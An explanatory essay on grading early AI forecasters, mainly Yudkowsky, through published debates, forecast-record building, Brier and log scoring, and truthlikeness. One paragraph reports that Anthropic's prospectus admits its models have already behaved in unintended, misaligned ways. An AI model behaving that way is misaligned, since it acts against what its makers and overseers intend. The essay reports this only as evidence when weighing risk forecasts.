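# How to judge the track records of early AI forecasters who were right about AI's importance and wrong about details

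## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

A track record is all of a person's past predictions and how they turned out, including the misses and the forgotten ones. People use track records to decide whom to believe about the future. This is awkward for artificial intelligence (AI), because several of the people who said earliest that AI would matter enormously were wrong about how or when it would arrive, or who would build it.

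Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist of AI, has a record of this sort. At the age of twenty, Yudkowsky (2000) argued in *The Plan to Singularity* that life as people know it would end when humanity either destroyed itself or invented better minds. A year later, in the mailing-list message *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) claimed to have worked out how to build such a mind himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, and planned to hire some very bright engineers to do it. He then expected it to arrive between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". No small team had built one by 2020. Large companies built the AI that did arrive, by training it with vast amounts of data and computing power.

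Informed people disagree about how to judge this history. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, called the record "at best fairly mixed" and advised readers to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied in a comment that this was plainly wrong. He argued that Yudkowsky had broken new ground on a very hard topic, and that for people who do that, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Both were judging the same predictions, and they agreed that Yudkowsky tends towards overconfidence.

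### Terms

A forecast is a statement about what will happen. "There is a 70% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow" is a good one because it specifies a place, a day and a probability. "The weather could turn" hardly qualifies, because it is consistent with any weather that follows.

Suppose two colleagues bet on whether a new railway station will open by June. The mayor cuts a ribbon in June, but the first train doesn't stop there until August. They can't settle the bet until they agree whether the ribbon-cutting or the first train counts as opening. Resolution means deciding, under a stated rule, whether the predicted event happened. It works best when people write the rule down before they know the answer, but almost nobody did that for predictions from 2000.

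Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated weather presenter gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about eighty of them. You can learn almost nothing about the presenter's calibration from one wet day, and it is hard to judge the calibration of a person famous for a single large prediction for the same reason.

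A reference class is the group we compare a forecaster or forecast with. An exam mark of 70% looks strong if the class averaged 50% and weak if it averaged 85%. An early AI forecaster could likewise look quite different depending on whether we compare them with the computer scientists of the day, other futurists, or everyone who announced around 2000 that some technology was about to change the world.

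This report relies most on the distinction between importance claims and detail claims. An importance claim about AI is a prediction that it would become one of the most consequential technologies, whatever its form or date. A detail claim is a prediction about who would develop it, how, when or where they would do so, or what would follow. For example, suppose someone in 1895 predicted that the motor car would remake cities, and that cars would run on steam and fill the streets by 1900. The prediction about cities is an importance claim, while the predictions about steam and the date are detail claims.

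How much a detail matters depends on the advice that came with it. If the man of 1895 told his friends to widen the roads, his mistake about steam is an incidental detail, because the advice holds despite it. If he told them to put their savings into boiler-makers, steam was a supporting detail and his friends lost their money. Yudkowsky's small team and his date around 2010 are also detail claims. They mattered a good deal to a donor deciding in 2001 whether to pay for that team, and much less to a student wondering whether AI was worth a career.

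### People

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By 2013, when it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it worked mainly on making such a system safe. By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI would almost certainly kill everyone.

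Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006. In November and December 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued there over whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, did more than anyone to popularize the idea of a coming "Singularity". In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) described it as a merger of human and machine intelligence into something bigger than either. He predicted human-level AI in 2029, basing the date mostly on the trend in computer hardware, as AI Impacts notes in its *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*.

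Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could be catastrophic but disagrees with him about much else, including how abruptly it will arrive. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, wrote a year-by-year story of how AI would develop up to 2026. In 2025 he led the team behind a second, more alarming one, *AI 2027*. Ben Garfinkel studies AI governance. Ngo has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

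### What had come true by late 2026

Any verdict on these people needs a fixed view of what has happened. Some of it is no longer in serious dispute.

AI is very widely used. OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies about 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in its share prospectus that more than half of the Fortune 500 had each brought it at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

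AI companies also earn substantial revenue. Anthropic's was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's summary of the company's amended filing (*Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, 2026). In 2023 it was $41 million. OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, but this figure is less certain because *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes it to an unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment.

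Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's own code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Anthropic sells Claude and did the counting itself, and the figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the decisions. Even if the true share of code is much lower, AI now writes working software at scale inside a leading technology company, which was still a forecast in 2000.

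The claim that AI would be important has come true in a modest form. AI is a major general-purpose technology with a large industry around it. Some of the claims about details have proved wrong. Yudkowsky had in mind a handful of engineers and a cluster of ordinary machines, but Anthropic alone has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing.

Three larger claims remain open. One is that AI will transform the economy. Output per hour in American business grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, against 1.5% in the previous business cycle, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The period of faster growth began three years before ChatGPT existed,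 so AI cannot account for all of the improvement. The latest quarterly revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI, multiplied by four, come to about $108 billion, or roughly 0.09% of a world output of $118 trillion. Revenue is a poor measure of benefit, since customers may gain far more than they pay, but it does show that the industry is far from dominating the economy. Neither company had reached an operating profit in that quarter.

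Investors expect much more. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But a share price is itself a forecast, so it can't establish whether another forecast was right.

It is also an open question whether we will get superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds at nearly everything. Nobody has shown such a system. This matters for scoring Yudkowsky in particular, because in 2000 he expected minds that would take over the direction of history, which is a much stronger claim than "AI will be important". ChatGPT's user numbers support only the weaker claim, so they aren't enough to mark him right.

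In the first risk factor of its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its models had already behaved in unintended and misaligned ways, meaning ways at odds with what their makers wanted. Companies pad such lists for legal protection, but here Anthropic was admitting to something that had already happened. That behavior falls a long way short of the catastrophe that Yudkowsky predicts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still counts loss of control over AI among the dangers, and he wrote after the share sale that "the most difficult safety work lies ahead of us", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to record it, so whenever anyone can check such a forecast, it has either failed or is still pending.

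An "open" forecast could still prove true or false. A claim without a date cannot fail yet, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 is still ahead, but Yudkowsky's date of 2008 or 2010 has passed.

### Three questions inside the word "right"

Much of the disagreement over early forecasters comes from treating three questions as one: whether the predicted event happened, whether the forecaster was justified in expecting it given what people could know at the time, and whether anyone should listen to that forecaster now.

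Whether a forecast came true and whether it was justified are separate questions. A gambler who stakes his savings on red because of a dream, and wins, was right about the wheel but had no good reason to bet. A surgeon who relies on good statistics to give a patient a 95% chance of survival may have been justified even if the patient dies. Garfinkel's complaint is largely about justification. He thought Yudkowsky had held his warnings from the early 2010s with far more confidence than the arguments of the time could support, though he wrote that his point was not necessarily that they were false. Replying that AI has since become enormously important does not meet this complaint, because it doesn't show that those arguments justified Yudkowsky's confidence.

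Whether to listen to these forecasters now is a question about deference, which means giving weight to an opinion because of who holds it, beyond the arguments offered. A person can be good at spotting important ideas early and bad at estimating probabilities, just as a friend who finds good restaurants before the critics do may be hopeless at guessing how long the queue will be. Garfinkel drew much the same distinction in his exchange with Ngo. He granted that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, but treated whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight as a separate question. Ngo answered that with questions this large, deference is mainly useful for finding out which ideas to take seriously, and much less so for setting exact probabilities.

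Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage, and called even that extremely high. Yudkowsky's figure was close to 100%. Both therefore think the danger deserves serious attention, but a reader who learns only that Yudkowsky was "right about AI" still doesn't know which estimate to use.

People can easily slide from one sense to another in good faith. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) describes how, as a journalist in 2015, he dismissed the people who worried about AI, and how wrong he now thinks he was. (He has since joined the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.) He concludes from how events turned out that speculative reasoning worked far better in this case than he had expected, and that he should now trust the same community much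 more about what comes next. Each step may be sound, but each needs its own evidence. Matthews partly concedes this, since he calls his new trust a blunt heuristic and remains very sceptical of forecasts of 30% economic growth a year.

### The order of the work

The order of the steps below is fixed because someone who changes it can usually reach whatever verdict they already favored.

1. Assemble the record. Collect the forecaster's predictions in their original words, with dates, and look as hard for the dull and forgotten ones as for the famous ones. Garfinkel deliberately picked out poor predictions, and he admitted that a complete survey would leave a better impression of Yudkowsky.
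2. Resolve and score each prediction. This includes deciding what to do with those that came partly true, and separating real forecasts from hopes and plans. In *The Plan to Singularity*, for instance, Yudkowsky called 2010 a target and expressly not the most likely date.
3. Choose the comparison before looking at how the forecaster fares in it. The other people in the comparison must have faced the same questions at about the same time.
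4. Ask how much luck could explain. When thousands of people make bold claims about the future, a few will be right whatever their methods.
5. Weigh the importance claim against the details, and sort the failed details into those that supported the forecaster's conclusion or advice and those that were incidental to it.
6. Decide how far the record carries over to the claim now in dispute. Someone who saw early that AI would matter has shown something, but it may not bear much on whether AI will kill everyone, or on what to do about it.

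## Assembling the record before scoring it

Yudkowsky has been writing about the future on the internet since the 1990s, so anyone could find enough material in an afternoon to make him look either foolish or prophetic. To avoid such selective quotation, a grader has to decide what belongs in the record before checking how any of it turned out.

### How to build a record

The first step is to choose the period and the sources. A grader might include everything Yudkowsky published between 1999 and 2010, including essays, mailing-list messages and the institute's web pages, but exclude conversations, because people remember predictions that came true better than ones that didn't. During a 2022 argument over Yudkowsky's record, one commenter recalled him saying at a party in March 2005 that an AI beating the champions at the board game Go would be a sign of real progress towards human-level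 AI. An AI did beat a champion in 2016, and the field then moved quickly. But the commenter was relying on a seventeen-year-old memory and admitted that the wording wasn't exact. If Yudkowsky also made predictions that evening that failed, people had little reason to remember them.

The grader next needs a rule for which statements to collect. "Every statement about what will happen after the date of writing" is workable because a second person could apply it and get roughly the same list, whereas "his main predictions" leaves the choice to the grader. The rule also has to cover repeated predictions of the same event. In 1999 Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself to superhuman level, and in 2001 he favored 2008 or 2010. He looks much more sober if the grader keeps only the first estimate rather than only the second. Counting both as separate misses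 may penalize him twice for one belief, so it is best to keep both and mark them as related.

For each prediction, the grader writes down the date, the exact words, the confidence and any conditions. If the author gave no probability, the grader should leave the probability blank, because a number added twenty years later reflects the grader's opinion of the author as much as the author's confidence.

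Each prediction then needs a resolution rule. With old predictions, the grader usually knows the outcome already and may be tempted to write a rule that gives the verdict they had in mind. One safeguard is to have somebody else write the rules, ideally without knowing who made the predictions. Conditional predictions need particular care, because one like "If the bridge closes, the shops will fail" is neither right nor wrong while the bridge stays open.

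Finally, at least two people should grade the predictions separately and publish how often they disagreed. Forecasters shouldn't be the only judges of their own work. Kurzweil has graded his own predictions, but Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019. Volunteers can make mistakes, but they have less to gain from grading generously. They also can't correct a biased list, since they grade only the predictions they are given.

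### How strict the standard should be

A writer who goes by Jotto999 asked for much more than this in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). The post opens with an imaginary financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be on the way, adds that nobody can know when, and takes credit every time the market falls. To earn credit as a forecaster, Jotto999 argued, a person has to do four things:

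- register the predictions in advance;
- word them so clearly that people will agree on whether the event happened;
- attach probabilities, so that others can check calibration;
- make enough of them to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

By this standard Yudkowsky had no meaningful forecasting record, and Jotto999's complaint was that he talked as if he had one. In April 2022 the forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, brought forward their expected date for a weak form of general AI by about five years. Yudkowsky mocked them for slowly reaching a position that he had jumped to six years earlier. He had not published a probability distribution of his own, so nobody could work out how much better he would have done. (Jotto999 also had trouble with exact wording. The post first said that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed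 this to "implied" after a reader objected that the quotations didn't show it.)

Yudkowsky replied that he had made a prediction. In April he had asked what Metaculus would be forecasting in three years, which implied that the date would move again. It moved by a similar amount a month later, and he claimed this as a success. One commenter pointed out that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten the remark. Another thought the prediction was too easy, and put the chance of a further five-year shift within three years at 80%.

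The first of those objections suggests a good way to test any vague prediction, which is to ask what outcome would have obliged the author to admit a mistake. If there isn't one, the prediction can't be scored. It should still go into the record with a note saying so, because readers ought to know how much of a forecaster's reputation rests on statements that could never have failed. The test also catches some predictions that sound clear. Even the Metaculus question on human-level AI, which was drafted with some care, contained ambiguities that could have prevented a resolution, although Jotto999 had heard several people say that the arrival of such AI would be too dramatic for anyone to argue about.

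Yudkowsky avoided giving dates because he thought that naming particular years harmed people's thinking, and he feared that his stated probabilities would be stupider than his intuitions. He conceded that his behavior seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and fairly asked how Yudkowsky could know whether his intuitions were any good if he never tested them. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say that forecasts about the next three years reveal little about someone's judgment of the next thirty. That may be so, but it is hard to see why someone whose short-term forecasts fail should get the benefit of the doubt on long-term ones.

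Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the standard was far too narrow. He gave the example of Linus Pauling, who did superb work in chemistry and later made bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C. Pauling expressed neither the chemistry nor the vitamin arguments as probability distributions over future events, but it would be odd to leave them out of his track record. Bensinger also argued that nobody can test the main claims about advanced AI with simple experiments today. People who ignore the quality of a thinker's arguments are therefore discarding most of their evidence.

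Bensinger also complained about inconsistency. Jotto999 had objected when Yudkowsky claimed a good track record based on loosely worded successes. But when Garfinkel listed Yudkowsky's equally loose failures and called the record mixed, Jotto999 shared the list approvingly. Bensinger would accept a narrow definition if people applied it to both successes and failures.

Bensinger is right about consistency, and this is awkward for both camps. The strict standard excludes both Yudkowsky's claim to have seen early that AI would matter and his wrong dates from 1999 and 2001, which came without probabilities. The little that remains includes a $100 bet at even odds with the economist Bryan Caplan on whether the world will survive until 2030. Yudkowsky and Christiano also bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance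 and Christiano 8%. Christiano said that agreeing on even this one bet had been hard, and that he expected the result to be mostly noise.

The broad standard has the opposite fault. It covers the early warnings, the early blunders and the arguments behind them, but it gives the grader so much freedom that an admirer and a critic can each reach the verdict they wanted. Elizabeth van Nostrand, another participant in the 2022 discussion, noted that precise forecasting works for only a small subset of problems, often not the most important ones, but is much harder to fake.

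The record should include every prediction, with a note of which of Jotto999's demands each one meets. Only predictions with probabilities and clear outcomes can support a statement about calibration. The rest can support a rougher judgment, such as "often early and often too sure", provided the successes and failures were chosen by the same rule.

### Garfinkel's list as a sample

*On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* judges a forecaster without first assembling his full record, and Garfinkel acknowledges this. He described his six examples as "cherry-picked" and regarded only two as fairly clear-cut failures. One was Yudkowsky's belief in 1999 that nanotechnology, meaning machines able to build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010" and would probably lead to human extinction. The other was the 2001 estimate of when his institute's AI would surpass human beings.

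Garfinkel's other four criticisms mostly concern how well Yudkowsky reasoned. He faulted Yudkowsky's position in the 2008 debate with Hanson, his confidence in the early arguments for AI risk, and his reliance on a mathematical argument about how rational agents must behave. He also thought that Yudkowsky had failed to acknowledge his mixed record. These may be good criticisms, but a reader has to study the arguments to judge them. Only two of the six criticisms concern predictions with a settled outcome.

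Even the two clear failures need to be broken down. The table shows how a grader might record them, along with the 1999 estimate for AI and a claim Garfinkel quotes about Flare, a programming language the institute was developing.

| Written | Prediction | Confidence and conditions | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology arrives by 2010 | "My own guess" | False, if the word means machines that can build to order from single atoms |
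| 1999 | If nanotechnology comes before superintelligence, people will deliberately misuse it | "Virtual certainty" | Untested, because neither has arrived |
| 1999 | An AI improves itself to superhuman level in 2020 | "Most realistic estimate" | False |
| 2001 | The institute's AI surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020 | "Only a guess", dependent on funding | False, unless the funding condition cancels it |
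| 2001 | Flare will solve problems that no other language realistically can | "We expect"; Yudkowsky may not have written it | No date, so no strict resolution |

The nanotechnology forecast combined a date for the technology, which was wrong, with a prediction of disaster if nanotechnology arrived first, which remains untested. Garfinkel is right that Yudkowsky expected both the technology and the danger soon, but recording the forecast as "predicted extinction by 2010, wrong" scores a claim he didn't quite make.

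After several days of argument, Garfinkel explained how he had chosen his examples and called his failure to do so at the start a significant oversight. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field. He concluded that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and that the older beliefs had proved wrong. In 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay treating human extinction by AI as nearly certain. Garfinkel thought many readers were accepting this on Yudkowsky's authority, so he wrote up the examples that came to mind first. He had meant to present them as the main beliefs behind each stage, but he realized he couldn't defend that claim and didn't want to spend the time on a full survey, so he labeled them cherry-picked. One commenter noticed that both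 clear failures come from the same very early stage, so they can't show much about the later ones.

Garfinkel argued in his defense that cherry-picking is normally bad but can be fair when people already hold someone in very high regard and that person often draws attention to his own successes. This is reasonable up to a point, because his readers had heard plenty about Yudkowsky's good calls and little about his nanotechnology predictions. But combining a one-sided list of failures with a one-sided list of successes doesn't make a fair sample, because nobody knows what both lists left out.

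A list of chosen failures can prove that failures exist, but not how common they are. Two bad misses in five predictions would be a poor record, and two in fifty would be a very good one. Garfinkel's list is therefore enough to show that Yudkowsky has made confident mistakes about technology. To support his further claim that Yudkowsky has a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, Garfinkel would need the full count that he decided not to make.

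### Old, disavowed and hedged predictions

The most detailed objection to Garfinkel's post came in the comments from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. Habryka said he could write a more damaging piece about any other central figure in effective altruism, the charitable movement that many people worried about AI belong to. That claim is easy enough to test by searching several people's old writing with the same effort. Garfinkel agreed that the point deserved thought, but he didn't accept that the nanotechnology forecast was an ordinary youthful mistake.

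Habryka thought it was unfair to use the essay against Yudkowsky, who was barely twenty when he wrote it. He compared this to digging up someone's school essay on communism, and said that as a teenager he himself had believed any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky had thought about his view at length and that it was a substantial part of his reason for founding his institute. It also closely resembled his present view, since in both cases he expected an emerging technology to kill everyone soon. Garfinkel has the stronger argument. Yudkowsky's age is a reason to give the prediction less weight, but it is fair to include it in his record because it helped lead him to found an institute.

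Habryka then said that Yudkowsky had disowned the work. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the writing of a different person with the same name. Another commenter answered that people can disavow an opinion, but that doing so doesn't erase a bad prediction from their record. Habryka replied that visibly learning from a mistake should still count for something.

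Both points can stand if the grader keeps the prediction and records the disavowal beside it, with its date and scope. The date matters because withdrawing a forecast for 2010 shows some judgment if it's done in 2003, but not if it's done in 2011, when the forecast has already failed. Garfinkel couldn't establish when Yudkowsky gave up his belief about nanotechnology. He found that Yudkowsky, in writing about his early errors, mainly discussed how he had underrated the problem of making AI safe and said little about why his forecasts had gone wrong. The scope matters because Yudkowsky's blanket disavowal covers only his work up to 2001, and in 2005 he still thought that a few brilliant people might be enough to build a human-level AI.

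Habryka cited a later dialogue as evidence that Yudkowsky had learned something. In it, Yudkowsky discusses "a certain teenaged futurist", plainly himself, and admits that the young man was wrong. But he objects to judging the futurist by modern standards, because almost nobody in 1999 was putting probability distributions on forecasts. Another commenter noted that Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and about prediction markets in 1996, so the idea was available even if few people used it. The customs of 1999 affect only whether Yudkowsky should have given probabilities, not whether the AI he predicted arrived.

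The last dispute was over the wording of the 2001 estimate. In the original passage, Yudkowsky called it "only a guess" and said it depended heavily on funding. Habryka concluded that it wasn't a very confident prediction, and that the range from 2005 to 2020 sounded more like a 70% interval than a 90% one. A well-calibrated person's 70% intervals miss three times in ten, so a single miss would be unremarkable, while 90% intervals miss only once in ten. Yudkowsky didn't state a probability, so a careful grader would leave it blank. The funding condition gives him less protection because he named no sum, and if any shortage of money could cancel the forecast, it could never have failed.

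The hedge also applies only to the date. Garfinkel's impression is that Yudkowsky was very confident at the time in the value of his technical work towards such an AI, and that the work has not held up well. A grader should record any claims about that work separately from the date.

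## Scoring a prediction that came partly true

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. It counted two of its ten predictions from 2025 as hits, three as misses and five as partly right. It gives half a point for a partly right prediction, so its score was 45%. The score would have been 20% with no credit for those five and 70% with full credit.

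To judge these forecasters, we have to decide how much credit to give a prediction that came partly true. This is easier if the forecaster gave probabilities, because someone who says 80% expects to be wrong about one time in five.

### Brier and log scores

The grader starts by splitting the forecast into claims that are each either true or false. Let p be the probability the forecaster gave to a claim, and let x be 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score for the claim is

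(p − x)²

and the score for a set of claims is the average. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Some authors add the error on the event to the error on its opposite, which doubles every figure, so it's worth checking before comparing scores from two places.)

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If she gave a claim probability p, she scores ln(p) if it came true and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. The best possible score is 0 and all the others are negative. If she says 80% and the event happens, she scores −0.22. If it doesn't happen, she scores −1.61. If she says 100% and it doesn't happen, she scores minus infinity, and later successes can't raise her total.

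Both scores are "proper", which means that a forecaster can expect to do best by stating the probability she really believes. Suppose she believes the chance is q but says p. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so nothing she says can change it. The term (p − q)² is zero only when she says what she believes. Her expected log score, q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also highest when p equals q.

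Some simple scores lack this property. Suppose we penalized her by the gap between p and x, without squaring it. If she believes 80% and says so, she expects an average penalty of 0.32. If she claims to be certain instead, she expects only 0.20, so she does better by exaggerating. Counting hits has a similar fault, because a forecaster who says 60% and one who says 99% both get one point when the event happens.

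Suppose a forecaster makes ten independent predictions about AI, and eight come true. If she gave each one 80%, this is the result she should have expected. Each hit has a squared error of 0.04 and each miss has a squared error of 0.64, so her Brier score, the average, is 0.16. There was only an 11% chance that all ten predictions would come true, so it isn't surprising that her scenario as a whole didn't happen.

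If she gave each prediction 95%, the same eight hits are fewer than the nine or ten she should have expected. Her Brier score is 0.18, when she should have expected about 0.05. This suggests that she was overconfident but doesn't prove it, since a well-calibrated forecaster would have about a 9% chance of getting eight or fewer right.

The Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.18 are close, and the log scores of −0.50 and −0.64 separate the two cases a little more. The two methods differ more as a forecaster approaches certainty. If she had given each prediction 99%, her Brier score would be 0.20, still better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Her log score would be −0.93, worse than the −0.69 for always saying 50%. The grader should choose a method before calculating any scores, especially for a forecaster who is often nearly certain. Either score also depends on how hard the questions were, so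 when forecasters answered different questions, graders use skill scores, which measure each forecaster against a comparator on the same questions.

### Events that come late

If someone predicts that an event will happen by the end of 2027 and it happens in February 2028, a grader who asks only whether the prediction came true has to mark it the same as one that missed by fifty years. A better method is to ask "Will it have happened by the end of year t?" for several years in a row and add up the squared errors. The table shows this calculation for an event that happens in 2028.

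| Forecast | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over several years | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 0.59 |
| Certain of 2027 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Certain of "not before 2030" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| What happened | No | No | Yes | Yes | |

Someone who is certain of a single year loses one point for every year of error, so being one year out loses one point and being ten years out loses ten. The forecaster who spread her probabilities does best here. If the event had come in 2027, though, she would still have lost 0.59 points, while the person who was certain of 2027 would have lost nothing.

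The grader also has to decide which year to stop at, and this can change who wins. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. The 2019 report marked this as a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. Suppose one forecaster was certain it would happen by the end of 2019, another was certain it never would, and each loses a point for every year they are wrong about whether it has happened yet. From 2019 to 2022, the first loses three points and the second loses one. If the count continues to 2026, the first still loses three, but the second loses five. A grader who picks the last year after seeing the outcome can therefore choose who wins.

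We can't calculate a total like this for Yudkowsky's 2001 estimate of when his institute's AI would surpass humans, because he gave no probabilities. But we can calculate how much the argument over his tone affects his score. If the range from 2005 to 2020 was a 70% interval, as Habryka thought, Yudkowsky gave at least a 70% chance that the AI would arrive by the end of 2020, and his squared error on that question is at least 0.49. If it was a 90% interval, the error is at least 0.81. Both are worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%.

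### Details that share a cause

The calculations for the ten predictions are valid only if the predictions are independent. The details of a scenario rarely are, because one event usually leads to the next.

The State of AI Report made three related predictions in 2022. It predicted that a big technology company would invest more than $1 billion in a company working on general AI or open-source AI, and Microsoft put another $10 billion into OpenAI. It predicted that organizations dedicated to AI alignment would receive more than $100 million, and counted Anthropic's raising of up to $4 billion as a hit. It also predicted that Nvidia, the chip maker, would form a strategic relationship with an organization trying to build general AI, and gave itself half a point because Nvidia invested in several. All three results owed a great deal to the rush of money into AI after ChatGPT came out. The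 report deserves credit for expecting that money, but two and a half points is a lot for predictions that overlap this much.

Misses can share a cause too. The forecasters predicted in 2021 that a large company would buy an independent maker of AI chips, and in 2022 that a well-known chip start-up would close or sell itself cheaply. Neither happened. Both predictions depended on the smaller chip companies soon giving up their independence, so the two mistakes are related.

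In the extreme case, ten details all follow from a single cause that has an 80% chance of happening. There is then an 80% chance that all ten come true and a 20% chance that none does. The forecaster's expected Brier score is still 0.16, but ten correct details now tell us no more about her than one would. Most real cases fall somewhere between this and full independence. If the outcomes of n details have an average correlation of r, they tell us about as much about her hit rate as this many independent details:

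n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten details with a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two.

Counting misses that share a cause as one miss can change the verdict on a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gave ten predictions 95% each and got two wrong. If one mistaken assumption caused both misses, she in effect made nine independent predictions and got one wrong. A well-calibrated forecaster would get at least one of nine wrong 37% of the time, so little evidence remains that she was overconfident.

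The remedy is to score the shared cause once, then score each detail using the probability the forecaster gave it if the cause occurred. The log score suits this well because probabilities multiply along a chain of events and their logarithms add. Suppose a forecaster gives an investment boom an 80% chance, and gives rising electricity prices a 95% chance if the boom comes. If both happen, she scores −0.22 for the boom and −0.05 for the prices, a total of −0.27. If prices would rise only in a boom, their overall chance of rising is 76%. A grader who scored the two predictions separately, at 80% and 76%, would give her −0.50, which penalizes her twice for the same doubt about the boom. If the boom never comes, the electricity prediction is untested and shouldn't count as another miss.

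Few early AI forecasters stated conditional probabilities. For the rest, the grader can only group the details by cause and report the number of groups.

### Counting mistakes when there are no probabilities

When forecasters gave no probabilities, the forecast with the fewest mistakes is not necessarily the closest to the truth, because some mistakes are bigger than others. There are eight planets in the solar system, so it is false that there are nine and false that there are nine billion, but the first claim is much closer. Philosophers have studied this kind of closeness, which they call truthlikeness, since the 1960s and have found it surprisingly hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes several attempts.

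The philosopher of science Karl Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if more truths follow from it and no more falsehoods do, or if fewer falsehoods follow and no fewer truths do. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that under this definition no false theory is ever closer to the truth than any other. Every truth added to a false theory brings new falsehoods with it. Suppose someone predicts that human-level AI will arrive in 2010, and then adds, correctly, that large companies will lead its development. The prediction now also implies that both things will happen, which is a new false claim.

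Counting only the true statements that follow from a claim doesn't work either. By that measure, the claim that there are nine planets and all of them are made of green cheese would be closer to the truth than the claim that there are nine planets, because more true statements follow from it. Listing a forecaster's hits and ignoring the misses has a similar problem, since anyone can improve such a record by predicting more things.

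Tichý suggested counting mistakes about a few basic features instead. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy, windy" has one mistake, and "cold, dry, still" has three. We can score a vague forecast by averaging the mistakes over all the kinds of weather it allows. With three features there are eight kinds, and a forecast that allows all of them averages 1.5 mistakes. A definite forecast with one mistake therefore scores better than a forecast that could never have been wrong, which seems sensible.

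Miller objected that the count depends on the words we use. He called the weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. In these terms, the real weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The table scores the same three forecasts in both vocabularies.

| Forecast in ordinary words | Mistakes | The same forecast in Miller's words | Mistakes |
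|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

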